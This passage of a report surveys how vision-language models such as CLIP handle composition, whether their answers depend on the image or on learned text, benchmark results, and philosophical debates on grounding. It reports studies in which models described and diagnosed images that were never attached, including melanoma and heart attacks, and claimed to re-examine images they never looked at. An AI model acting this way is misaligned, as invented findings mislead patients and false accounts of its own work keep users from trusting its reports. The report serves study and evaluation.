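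For captions with objects, attributes and relations, five of the seven models scored between one and five points higher with the short captions than with the full ones, and OpenCLIP scored less than one point higher. CE-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on wrong captions, scored higher with the full captions. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that combining the parts accounts for only some of the decline.

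This conclusion doesn't extend to binding, as in the example of the cube and the sphere. The replacement word never names anything else annotated in the photograph, so a model can reject the wrong caption just by detecting that there is no chair. The study measures how well models recognise the parts of a long caption, and a model that treats the caption as a bag of words could in principle get a perfect score.

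The researchers also found that accuracy on each kind of element fell mainly as the number of elements of that kind increased. In captions with all three kinds, each additional attribute lowered accuracy on attributes by about three to four points, while additional objects tended to raise it. The researchers suggest that models have limited capacity for several elements of the same kind.

The design of the test could produce some of this pattern. The test set each caption against four wrong versions. If the caption had one attribute, all four changed that attribute, but if it had four, they could each change a different one. A model that recognises any given attribute 90% of the time would pass about 90% of the captions with one attribute but only 66% of those with four, even if longer captions made no attribute harder to recognise. All the models in the study, including the one built from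 Qwen3-VL, compare embeddings, so the results may not apply to models that answer in text.

### Objective, data and readout

Some of the failures come from the training objective, some from the data and some from the *readout*, the step that turns the encoders' output into an answer. For CLIP, the readout is the cosine between two summary vectors.

CLIP has trouble with left and right mostly because it compares a summary vector of the image with one of the text. The image's patch vectors do contain position information, and LLaVA can use it. Fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA's data doesn't help as long as CLIP still compares summary vectors.

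The effects of the objective and the data are harder to separate for colours and other properties. Hardly any of the other captions in a training batch will describe the same objects with their colours exchanged, so a model can nearly always satisfy the contrastive loss by treating captions as bags of words. Near misses must be much more common in Uselis and colleagues' artificial scenes, which draw on a small set of colours and shapes, and models trained on them with the same kind of loss learned to bind. Models can therefore learn binding with this objective, but they have little reason to when trained on ordinary captions. NegCLIP's results suggest that adding swapped captions afterwards does not adequately make up for this.

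Handling negation depends more on the training data and the text encoder. No part of an image corresponds to an absent object, so the text encoder has to represent the absence, and captions rarely mention what is absent. Alhamoud and colleagues' gains from training on negated captions support this explanation, but current language models still make mistakes with negation, which suggests that training on text does not fully solve the problem.

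Models' grasp of size and number remains the hardest to judge. When Miranda and colleagues matched phrases to image crops, models still scored close to chance or below it on both, but cropping is a poor way to test either, since it can cut away the objects that a model has to compare or count.

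## Whether an answer comes from the image or from learned text

A generative multimodal model can often answer a question about a picture without using the picture, because its language model has learned from text what things are usually like. An answer shows *visual dependence* if changing the relevant part of the image changes the answer to match. Visual dependence is different from accuracy. Suppose one model says "four legs" about every dog, while another counts the legs and is right 95% of the time. If both are tested on ordinary photographs of dogs and on copies edited to add a fifth leg, the first model will still say "four legs" about the edited copies.

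| | Ordinary photographs | Edited photographs | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "four" | nearly 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Counts the legs | 95% | 95% | about 90% |

On ordinary photographs, the model that never counts gets the higher score.

The definition specifies the "relevant part" of the image because a model can use the image without using that part. The first model may well use the image to recognise a dog, and would answer "two" if shown a chicken, so its answer depends on the species in the picture but not on the legs. A good test also includes edits that shouldn't affect the answer, since a model that changed its answer after every edit would be no better. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), which uses altered optical illusions, counts a model as reliable only if it changes its answer when an edit reverses the truth and keeps it when an edit does not.

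### Questions without their images

The simplest test is to leave the image out. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image attached. They counted a response as a *mirage* if it described the missing image without expressing doubt or stating an assumption. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. Adding the kind of instructions evaluators commonly use raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. These were leading models in late 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

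The invented details can include serious diagnoses. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose a nonexistent image in each of five medical fields. It named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, and its common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Such a model may diagnose cancer when a photograph of someone's skin has failed to upload.

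A detailed description is poor evidence that a model used an image, and so is the model's own account of what it did. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites a study in which models generated claims of re-examining an image without doing so.

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models the questions from six benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without them. This ratio overstates what the models can work out from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 75% with images on four-option questions would keep a third of its accuracy by guessing at random. If $A$ is accuracy and $c$ the accuracy of random guessing, a fairer ratio is

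$$\frac{A_{\text{without}}-c}{A_{\text{with}}-c}.$$

Asadi and colleagues don't make this correction, but they report enough counts to calculate it for three benchmarks: MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy).

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Simple ratio | Ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
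| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

These figures also conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy the images added. For Gemini 3 Pro on the last two benchmarks, accuracy without images was slightly smaller. The two analyses may have used different settings.

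MMMU-Pro leaves out questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 still answered nearly half of the remaining questions correctly without images. Some questions may have leaked into its training data, and the wording of others gives away the answer. To find out how much the wording can give away, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on about 573,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat every frontier model tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists presumably hadn't practised on the benchmark's questions, so the comparison is a poor measure of medical skill, but the result shows that a model can top this benchmark without seeing any images.

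Benchmark builders often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when told this than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image, so the usual check probably misses some questions. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the benchmark only when it answers as if an image were present. It may instead just answer more cautiously when told to guess. They did not examine the model's internal workings to determine which explanation is right.

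A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one, just as someone who knows that dogs have four legs can still count the legs in a photo. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which tries to detect mirages from a model's internal states, labels each response by comparing the model's answers with and without the image. It treats this label as a proxy because the output alone can't show whether the model used the image.

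The best evidence in *MIRAGE* that models use images comes from questions they couldn't answer without them. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. Luck explains part of this loss, since if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions. With the images, the models scored between 67% and 73% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, so the images evidently made the difference on most of them. On MicroVQA the scores fell to between 15% and 23%, about the level of guessing, though the filter tends to leave the hardest questions.

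### Images that contradict common knowledge

Swapping an image for one with a different correct answer is more informative than removing it, because removal changes everything at once. The most controlled swap changes only the detail the question is about. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made such edits to familiar things. For example, they added a leg to 91 kinds of animal and a stripe to the Adidas logo. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", and discarded edited images in which the change was unclear.

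They tested five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and later added GPT-5. All have since been superseded.

| What the picture shows | Average of the five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Altered car and shoe logos | 6.1% | 15.0% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 25.8% |
| Starting positions in chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) with a piece missing or replaced | 26.3% | 84.7% |
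| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Optical illusions, half of them altered | 50.9% | 48.5% |
| Grids with one cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 18.2% |
| Average | 17.1% | 30.7% |

The five models correctly answered every question about a sample of unedited pictures. On the edited pictures, about 76% of their answers were the ones that would have been right for the familiar version. The models were not only confused by being asked for a number, because on yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" they were right about all the original pictures but only 25% of the edited ones.

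Optical illusions show most clearly that a model can answer accurately without relying on the image. In one well-known illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. Vo and colleagues also drew versions in which the two really are unequal. o3 was right about 92% of the original illusions and 9% of the altered ones, so it gave the textbook answer about nine times out of ten whatever the picture showed. Anyone who tested it only on the originals would have concluded that it was less easily fooled by illusions than people are.

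Some of the models' errors on the grids evidently come from the rest of the image rather than from learned text. Vo and colleagues invented the patterns, so the models can't have memorised them. Yet over half of the wrong answers matched the number that would fit the pattern in the surrounding cells.

The perfect scores on unedited pictures also don't prove that the models can count. A model can answer that a Sudoku grid has nine rows without using the image. If it can't count lines in any picture, it will also get a ten-row grid wrong, most likely by answering "nine". Testing whether a model can count requires pictures with no familiar answer.

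### Lines, circles and blocks

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) introduced BlindTest, a test of this kind made up of simple geometric drawings. In one task, the model has to count five to nine overlapping circles arranged in two rows like the Olympic rings. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) describes other BlindTest tasks, including counting how often two lines cross, naming the circled letter in a string and following a coloured path across a map. The models of 2024 averaged 58% on BlindTest. They could count separate circles but had trouble when the circles overlapped.

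*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) is a harder successor, with 388 questions of 22 types based on tests and textbooks for children. Two annotators had to agree that each answer followed largely from the picture rather than from language. Sixteen adults took the whole test. These are some of their scores and those of the two best models.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
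|---|---|---|---|
| Find the one that differs | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% |
| Connect the lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Solve a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Count blocks in a 3D pile | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Continue a pattern of rotations | 100% | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| All 22 types | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

On a short version with 20 questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored above the average three-year-old and about 20 points below the average six-year-old. The children all came from one school, so the ages are only a rough guide.

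Scores have risen quickly since. In 2026 Seed, the AI research team of the Chinese company ByteDance, published a table in which one model scores 98.6% on BlindTest, 77.4% on Vo and colleagues' edited images and 60.6% on BabyVision. The lowest BlindTest score in the table is 77.2%, well above the 2024 average. Scores on the edited images vary more, from 21.4% to 77.4%. Developers report these results themselves. The tests are also public, so training on similar pictures may account for some of the improvement.

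The best models now rarely make the mistakes with crossing lines and overlapping circles that made news in 2024. Edited pictures still mislead the best models fairly often, and some current models get most of these pictures wrong. The largest remaining gap is on BabyVision, where a model score of 60.6% is more than 30 points below the adults' score.

A test of professional chart reading by Surge AI, a data vendor, gives some indication of whether the newest frontier models answer from the image. Its *DAYJOB* page lists scores of 71.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, 71% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The charts include survival curves and contour maps, so a wrong answer could result from a lack of expertise as easily as from a failure to see the lines.

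### Three places where an answer can go wrong

When a model says that a five-legged dog has four legs, the image encoder may have failed to represent the fifth leg. Or the encoder may have represented it, but the language model can't use that information. Or the language model may usually be able to use such information, but its prior knowledge about dogs overrides it here. Probing the encoder and testing the model on a similar task with unfamiliar objects can help distinguish these explanations.

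| Explanation | Probe on the encoder | Full model on unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder lacks the information | fails | fails |
| The language model doesn't use it | succeeds | fails |
| Prior knowledge overrides it | succeeds | succeeds |

Vo and colleagues studied LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model whose language model has half a billion parameters. At three points in the model, they trained probes to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals. They also trained probes to distinguish pictures of four rectangles from pictures of five, for which the model has no usual number to rely on. Guessing would score 50% on either task.

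| | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe after the projector | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The model output "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, even though a probe could extract the right number from its last layer. Vo and colleagues conclude that encoders detect the extra leg but language models override this information with memorised knowledge.

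The first half of this conclusion is well supported for this model. The animal probe may have learned to detect traces of editing, because an image generator added the fifth legs, but the probes did even better on the rectangles, which don't have this problem.

The second half is only partly supported. What the model has learned about animals can't explain why it got a third of the rectangle pictures wrong, so much of its difficulty comes from not using information it has, which is the second explanation. Prior knowledge probably makes this worse, as its almost constant answer of "four" suggests. The experiment can't measure by how much, because always answering "four" already scores 50% on the animals, and a model can hardly do worse.

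Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion for a larger model. They showed o4-mini labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, then told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, so the model mostly stopped giving the expected number but still rarely found the right one. GPT-4.1 reached 60.8% accuracy with the same help, though a model that has just seen a five-legged animal and been told to expect an unusual number can get many of these right by guessing "five".

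Researchers can also switch off some of a model's attention. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) describes experiments that did this while models identified parts of objects. This weakened the image features, and the language model could partly make up for the loss. That ability is useful when the object is normal, but a model that fills in a blurry dog's legs from what it knows about dogs will be wrong if the image has been edited to change the legs.

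In *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026), rewarding a model during training for attending to the right region of the image improved its answers. This reward alone worked about as well as combining it with a reward for correct answers. The researchers conclude that current models are limited more by perception and by finding the right place to look than by reasoning. However, Vo and colleagues report that models can answer wrongly even when they attend to the correct region.

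*VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites further research that traces perceptual failures to the language model despite adequate encoders. Similarly, LLaVA can tell left from right using CLIP's own encoder. Encoders may still be too weak for finer tasks, such as following one line through a tangle, which requires much more detail than telling four rectangles from five. Outsiders can't attach probes to closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, so they have to diagnose frontier systems from their answers alone.

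Chen and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for the BabyVision failures. They think models turn shapes into something like verbal descriptions and lose the exact contours. If this were the whole problem, models that answer by drawing should do much better. On an adapted version of the test, the best of three image generators scored 18.3%, and none solved any of the mazes. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for written answers, but they give the explanation little support.

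### Expectation, prompts and tools

People also tend to see what they expect when they have only a glance, but they make few mistakes when they look slightly longer. Vo and colleagues showed the animal pictures to 78 people for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. After 0.2 seconds, people gave the right number for about half of the edited animals and the usual number for about a third. After two seconds, they gave the right number for about 94%.

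Relying on expectation can also be reasonable. Suppose that an observer's leg count is right 95% of the time and that one dog in 100,000 has five legs. If a four-legged dog looks five-legged in 5% of cases, then after a count of five

$$\frac{P(\text{five legs})}{P(\text{four legs})}\approx\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\frac{1}{100{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{5{,}000},$$

and "four" is still by far the better answer. With a noisy view of the picture, prior knowledge should win. This makes the second and third explanations harder to separate, because a model that extracts little from the image has good reason to fall back on what is usual. But it doesn't excuse the final mistake. The question is about this picture, and the remedy for a noisy count is to look again.

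Asking models to rely on the image or check their answers does little by itself. Telling the five models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image raised their average accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7.

Image resolution mattered little on the edited pictures too. Increasing the width or height from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised average accuracy from 15.4% to 18.3%. On other tasks resolution matters more, and lowering it sometimes helps. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on pictures with hidden content that becomes visible from a distance. The models found the content when the images were shrunk, but at full size they attended to background detail.

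The evidence is better for tools and methods that isolate the relevant part of the picture. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their edited images, average accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, and the share of answers matching the familiar version fell by more than half. Models trained to point at each object before counting also did much better with animals. One, Molmo-72B, was right about 90% of the animals when it pointed.

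A model that can crop and enlarge images could in principle do this itself. With such tools, o4-mini scored 25.1%, compared with 23.2% without them. It used them on only about 30% of the questions, and on those it averaged 51.6%. That figure may overstate how much the tools help, since the model could have used them mainly where they were likely to help. On the animals, it used them more often than average, but when it did, it was right only 8.3% of the time.

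## Whether the models' words refer to things in the world

When a model names the dog in a photograph, its word "dog" might be about dogs only because people interpret it that way, just as a tide table is about the tides only because people print it and read it that way. *Referential grounding* is the relation by which an internal state is about a thing in the world, independently of an interpreter. Tests of recognition, binding and visual dependence don't show whether a model has it, because they measure what a model does with pictures and words that people have already interpreted.

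### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the *symbol grounding problem* for the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more unknown characters, never to the things they stand for. A program that only rearranges symbols is in the same position, so any meaning in its output comes from the people who read it. Harnad developed the problem from John Searle's Chinese Room argument about understanding.

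As a remedy, Harnad proposed connecting symbols to representations derived from the senses, including ones that pick out the constant features of a category. He expected neural networks to be good at learning these features, and CLIP looks much like the kind of network he had in mind.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and argue that no system can learn this relation from form alone. In their best-known example, two castaways on separate islands exchange messages by undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, and when it uses the word "coconut",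 the word seems to have meaning only for the people who receive it.

Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would give itself away when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so the prediction now looks doubtful. They therefore retell the story with an octopus that never gives itself away. Its messages still seem meaningless, so the argument about meaning doesn't depend on the prediction about behaviour.

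### The argument for images

Both stories suggest that images would help, and the reasoning can be set out in four lines:

1. A system's words have meaning only if something links them to the things they name.
2. A model trained only on text has no such link.
3. Images provide one.
4. So a model trained on images and text has meaning that a text-only model lacks.

The fourth line doesn't follow from the first three, even if they are true, because the first line establishes only that a link is necessary, and the conclusion depends on its being sufficient. The files on a camera's memory card have a causal link to the dogs that walked past the lens, yet nobody thinks that the camera means anything by them. Bender and Koller were more careful, allowing that a model might learn meaning if its training text came with other data, but only as far as those data reflect what speakers intend to communicate.

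### A thinker without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that there could be *pure thinkers*, which think without any capacity to sense. The idea goes back to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created floating in empty space with no sensations and argued that the man would still know that he existed. A pure thinker could also do logic and mathematics and reflect on its own thoughts.

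Chalmers accepts that a thinker without senses would lack concepts that depend on a particular kind of experience, such as the way red looks, and might be able to think little about its surroundings. He concludes that language models' lack of senses doesn't by itself rule out that they think, though he doesn't claim that they do.

This is persuasive for numbers and for thoughts about oneself, which least need a link to anything outside the thinker. But the words that matter for CLIP are ones like "zebra" and "fire engine". A thinker that happened to imagine a striped horse would not thereby be thinking about real zebras. Chalmers therefore gives a good reason to reject the first line of the argument as a claim about all words, but that line still seems right for the names of visible things. The link to those things doesn't have to be a sense organ, though.

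### Links that run through other people

The second line, that text-only models have no link to the world, is the least convincing. People write "zebra" largely because there are zebras, so text about zebras carries information about them, just as smoke carries information about fire. The chain from the animals to a language model runs through many writers, but human knowledge often depends on chains like this. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium, which most people can talk about only because of what others have told them.

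Since the 1970s, philosophers of language have explained reference partly by the chains through which speakers pass names to one another. In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that someone who has picked up the name "Feynman" from other speakers refers to Feynman, even if all they know is that he was a physicist. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extend this approach to AI, arguing that the strings in the training data have histories that lead back to the things named, and that this may be enough for the models' words to refer. Without such a history, resemblance does little to establish reference. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because he played no part in how the track was made.

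Harnad disagrees in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings. He is answering an anonymous correspondent who had compared language models to blind people, who know a great deal about colour from what others tell them. Harnad accepts that words can be grounded indirectly, through other words. His group has estimated that someone who already knows about 1,000 words could learn the rest of a dictionary from definitions alone. But those 1,000 words need direct grounding, which for Harnad is the ability to recognise and handle the things they name. Blind people have that ability through their other senses, and they use it to make sense of what sighted people tell them. Harnad argues that a language model has no directly grounded words from which to start.

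Models and people do differ in how they are connected to the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière largely concede. In a blog post about their published paper, they say that models depend on human go-betweens for everything, whereas people do so only for some things. It is still disputed whether the system itself must have direct contact with the things its words refer to. Harnad asks what it would take for words to mean something *to* the model, whereas on Kripke's account, speakers who refer to Feynman need only belong to a community in which somebody once met him.

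### Five kinds of grounding

The question is difficult partly because "grounding" has several meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. This report adds the examples from image-text models in the table.

| Kind | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | A state in the model is about dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations | CLIP's embedding of "dog" is close to its embeddings of dog photographs |
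| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog" goes with "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | The interpretations of two speakers | A chatbot asks which of two dogs the user means |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | A program looks up a breed in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds connect representations with other representations. An image embedding is a list of numbers, like a text embedding, so connecting the two doesn't settle what either is about. The same objection applies to a proposal by Anders Søgaard, which Eichholtz (2023) describes and criticises in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*. Søgaard suggested matching the vectors for words in a language model with the vectors for objects in a vision model, since there is evidence that the two sets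 can have the same geometry. But even a perfect match would only connect one set of vectors with another.

Coelho Mollo and Millière classify Harnad's own remedy as sensorimotor grounding and reject it for the same reason. That classification fits his 1990 proposal better than his blog post, where grounding connects the word "apples" with apples. His replies show that he agrees with them that reference is the issue, though they disagree about how a system gets it.

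### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for referential grounding from philosophical theories of how brain states come to be about things.

The *information condition* requires a causal-informational relation, which exists when a series of causes, however indirect, makes an internal state a sign of something in the world. In simplified terms, a state $s$ carries information about dogs if

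$$P(\text{dog}\mid s)>P(\text{dog}).$$

Suppose that 10% of all pictures show a dog, but 90% of the pictures that put a model into state $s$ do. The state then carries information about dogs, but the correlation alone doesn't make the 10% of cases without a dog mistakes. Smoke is also correlated with fire, yet smoke from a smoke machine isn't a mistake. Representations can be wrong, so for the state to represent dogs, something more than correlation has to determine what it is supposed to indicate.

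The *selection condition* requires that evolution, learning or training kept a state because of the information it carried. For example, natural selection preserved certain neurons in the visual cortex because they detected edges, which was useful. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and a neuron that fires when there is no edge has misfired. Theories that explain content by functions of this kind are called *teleosemantic*.

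Language models don't obviously meet the selection condition. Their basic training rewards predicting the next token, and a model can succeed or fail at that whatever the facts are. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on *preference tuning*, a later stage in which workers rank a model's answers, with instructions to prefer those that are honest, harmless and helpful. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward for further training. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so training keeps internal states that help the model get facts about the world right. If the model later gives a false answer, it has failed at something its training selected for. The argument doesn't require the model to be accurate, since an animal that often flees from harmless shadows still has states for detecting predators.

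The 2023 version also suggests that a model can temporarily acquire such a function from examples in its prompt. In an earlier experiment, GPT-3 received some colour names with their numerical codes and then had to produce the codes for new names. The standard of success came from outside the model's ordinary task, though it was only a table of numbers.

### Why CLIP might fail where a chatbot succeeds

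CLIP easily meets the information condition, because a photograph carries more direct information about a dog than a sentence does. But CLIP is trained to match each photograph with its own caption, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this kind of learning can't meet the other condition, which requires a standard of being right about the world. CLIP is therefore a poor candidate for referential grounding, even though a chatbot that has never processed an image may be a good one.

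They use a thought experiment to show that sensorimotor grounding differs from referential grounding. In it, an implant records everything a person perceives and does from birth, and a model learns from millions of such recordings to predict what comes next. The model's word for a football would have ample sensorimotor grounding, because it would be connected with the sight of the ball, the sound of a kick and the movement of a leg. But training would still only reward the model for continuing a recording correctly, just as a language model's training only rewards it for continuing a text correctly.

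In a robot system called SayCan, a language model turns "bring me an apple" into steps such as finding the apple and picking it up, and separate software moves the robot. The language model learns nothing from whether the robot gets the apple, so the robot's body does not help the model's words refer to things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with an agent in a virtual world that learns from rewards to pick up the object with a given name. They have little doubt that this agent's words refer to the objects in that world.

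### The three versions

Coelho Mollo and Millière substantially revised their 2023 preprint before publishing it in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026, and their position on multimodal models changed slightly.

| Version | Models with images | Models with bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 preprint | Images are neither necessary nor sufficient. CLIP and DALL-E 2 are poor candidates. A multimodal model may qualify if, for example, it can learn a suitable task from its prompt. | SayCan's body is irrelevant. The rewarded agent in a virtual world qualifies. |
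| 2025 revision | Images are neither necessary nor sufficient. CLIP is still a poor candidate. A language model joined to an image encoder by a superficial mapping keeps whatever grounding it had. | SayCan's body adds nothing. Training a model on the success of physical actions can strengthen its grounding. |
| 2026 publication (abstract) | Language models can have referential grounding without images. | They can also have it without a body. |

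The abstract of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) claims only that a model doesn't need images or a body for its words to refer to things. The blog post adds that these aren't sufficient either, since a model that takes in pixels "still needs the right learning history" to represent more than patterns of pixels. Neither the abstract nor the post mentions CLIP. The post is most positive about robots such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language and actions, because some of their internal states persist through training by helping the robot act successfully.

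The 2025 revision matters most for current generative models, many of which join an image encoder to a language model. It implies that such a system can refer to dogs, but only because of its text training. If the language model was left unchanged when the two were joined, the encoder provides sensorimotor grounding but adds nothing to reference. But many developers train the language model further on questions about images. Where that training rewards correct answers about what a picture shows, it sets much the same kind of standard as preference tuning, and the model is given the pictures as well. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, these models should be better candidates for reference than text-only chatbots.

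### Applying the test to CLIP

It is less clear that CLIP itself fails. Most captions are true of their photographs, and a caption usually contains the word "dog" because there was a dog in front of the camera. A state that tracks dogs therefore helps CLIP match pictures with captions, and training might well preserve the state for that reason.

A state in CLIP can track the use of "dog" in captions without responding only to dogs. Suppose that 100 photographs have captions containing "dog". Ninety show dogs, six show wolves of a kind that photographers nearly always mistake for dogs, and four show an empty basket. A state that responds only to dogs helps CLIP match 90 of these photographs to their captions, while a state that also responds to those wolves helps it match 96. Training therefore favours the second state, which reproduces the photographers' mistake.

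But preference tuning has the same flaw. If the workers who rank answers share a false belief about wolves, training rewards the model for repeating it. The company may have told the workers to prefer true answers, but only their rankings change the model's parameters. In both cases training rewards the model for matching what people write or choose, which usually agrees with the facts. If that is enough for a chatbot's words to refer to things in the world, it is hard to see why it isn't enough for CLIP.

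The 2025 revision makes this harder still, because it offers a more tentative argument that predicting text can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways of describing the world than there are states of the world to describe. In a toy world with 10 possible states and 100 sentence patterns that fit any of them, a model could memorise all 1,000 sentences, or learn the 10 states and 100 patterns separately, which is only 110 things. Training that favours compact solutions will favour internal states that track the world. The same reasoning applies to CLIP, since dogs appear in many different photographs and captions, and recognising the dog is a more compact way to match them than memorising each pairing.

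The chatbot does have one advantage over CLIP in that it produces statements, which are true or false. CLIP produces a cosine between a picture and a text that a user supplied, and a cosine of 0.30 isn't a claim about anything. But a state inside CLIP's image encoder could still have the function of detecting dogs.

If so, there is still the question of what exactly the state represents. The state in the example might represent dogs and misrepresent the wolves, or it might represent dogs-or-certain-wolves and never misrepresent them. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, and it affects theories of human thought as well. It arises for many of CLIP's states, such as the neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to "$$$". It also arises for the apple labelled "iPod". CLIP gets the apple wrong if its function is to detect objects, but perhaps not if its function is to predict captions.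 In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the similar possibility that models represent real features of the world that correspond to no human concept.

### Replies to the vector grounding argument

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Florin Cojocariu (2026) accepts that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but denies that language models have it. He argues that a language model's link to the world is inherited, like ancestry, and that the model is not closely coupled to the things its text is about. He adds that no test in language can distinguish a grounded model from one that has only mastered the language.

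The complaint about ancestry is strong against text-only models, but a rival account of human speech that required coupling would wrongly imply that people cannot refer to Julius Caesar, since nobody alive has any coupling with him. The complaint is weaker against a model that is processing a photograph. If editing the picture changes the answer to match, the answer depends on the picture the model is processing. Visual-dependence tests therefore measure something close to coupling. They also partly avoid the worry about purely linguistic tests, because the experimenter can change the picture while keeping the question the same.

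Two readers objected more radically in comments on the blog post. Wolfgang Stegemann argued that no causal relation, however complicated, can amount to meaning. A thermometer correlates with the temperature without understanding it, and in his view fine-tuning only adds complexity. Wojciech Kryszak asked how a language model differs from a simple industrial controller. Engineers also choose the controller's internal states because those states guide successful behaviour.

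Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept much of this. They claim only that some internal states have content, and they say this doesn't imply understanding, any more than a neuron that represents an edge understands edges. On their account, a thermostat's sensor probably represents the temperature in a minimal way. This is consistent, but it means that reference requires very little, and people who wonder whether a chatbot means what it says are usually asking about something more. Stegemann's position has the opposite problem, because if no causal explanation could ever be enough, it is hard to explain how brain chemistry produces meaning. Kryszak raises this question himself.

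A further objection concerns the selection condition. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to assemble an exact physical copy of him. The copy would talk just as he did, but it has no history, so its thoughts are about nothing on a theory that requires a history. Likewise, on such a theory, random numbers that happened to match a chatbot's parameters would produce the same answers about zebras without referring to zebras. Defenders of historical theories usually accept this result. Anyone who finds it absurd has a reason to base meaning on what a system does now instead of on its history.

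### Meaning as conceptual role

According to *conceptual-role semantics*, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and thoughts. To understand "bachelor" is to connect it with "unmarried" and "man" in the right ways. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that language models plausibly capture much of this kind of meaning. They note that many meaningful words, such as "justice", don't refer to anything one could point to, and that people can understand a description of something that doesn't exist.

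If this is right, words don't need a link to the things they name in order to have meaning, and the argument for images starts from a mistake. Understanding would then depend on whether a model connects its concepts correctly, which researchers can test. CLIP would do rather badly because it has a poor grasp of taxonomy, negation and relations, while a text-only language model could do well.

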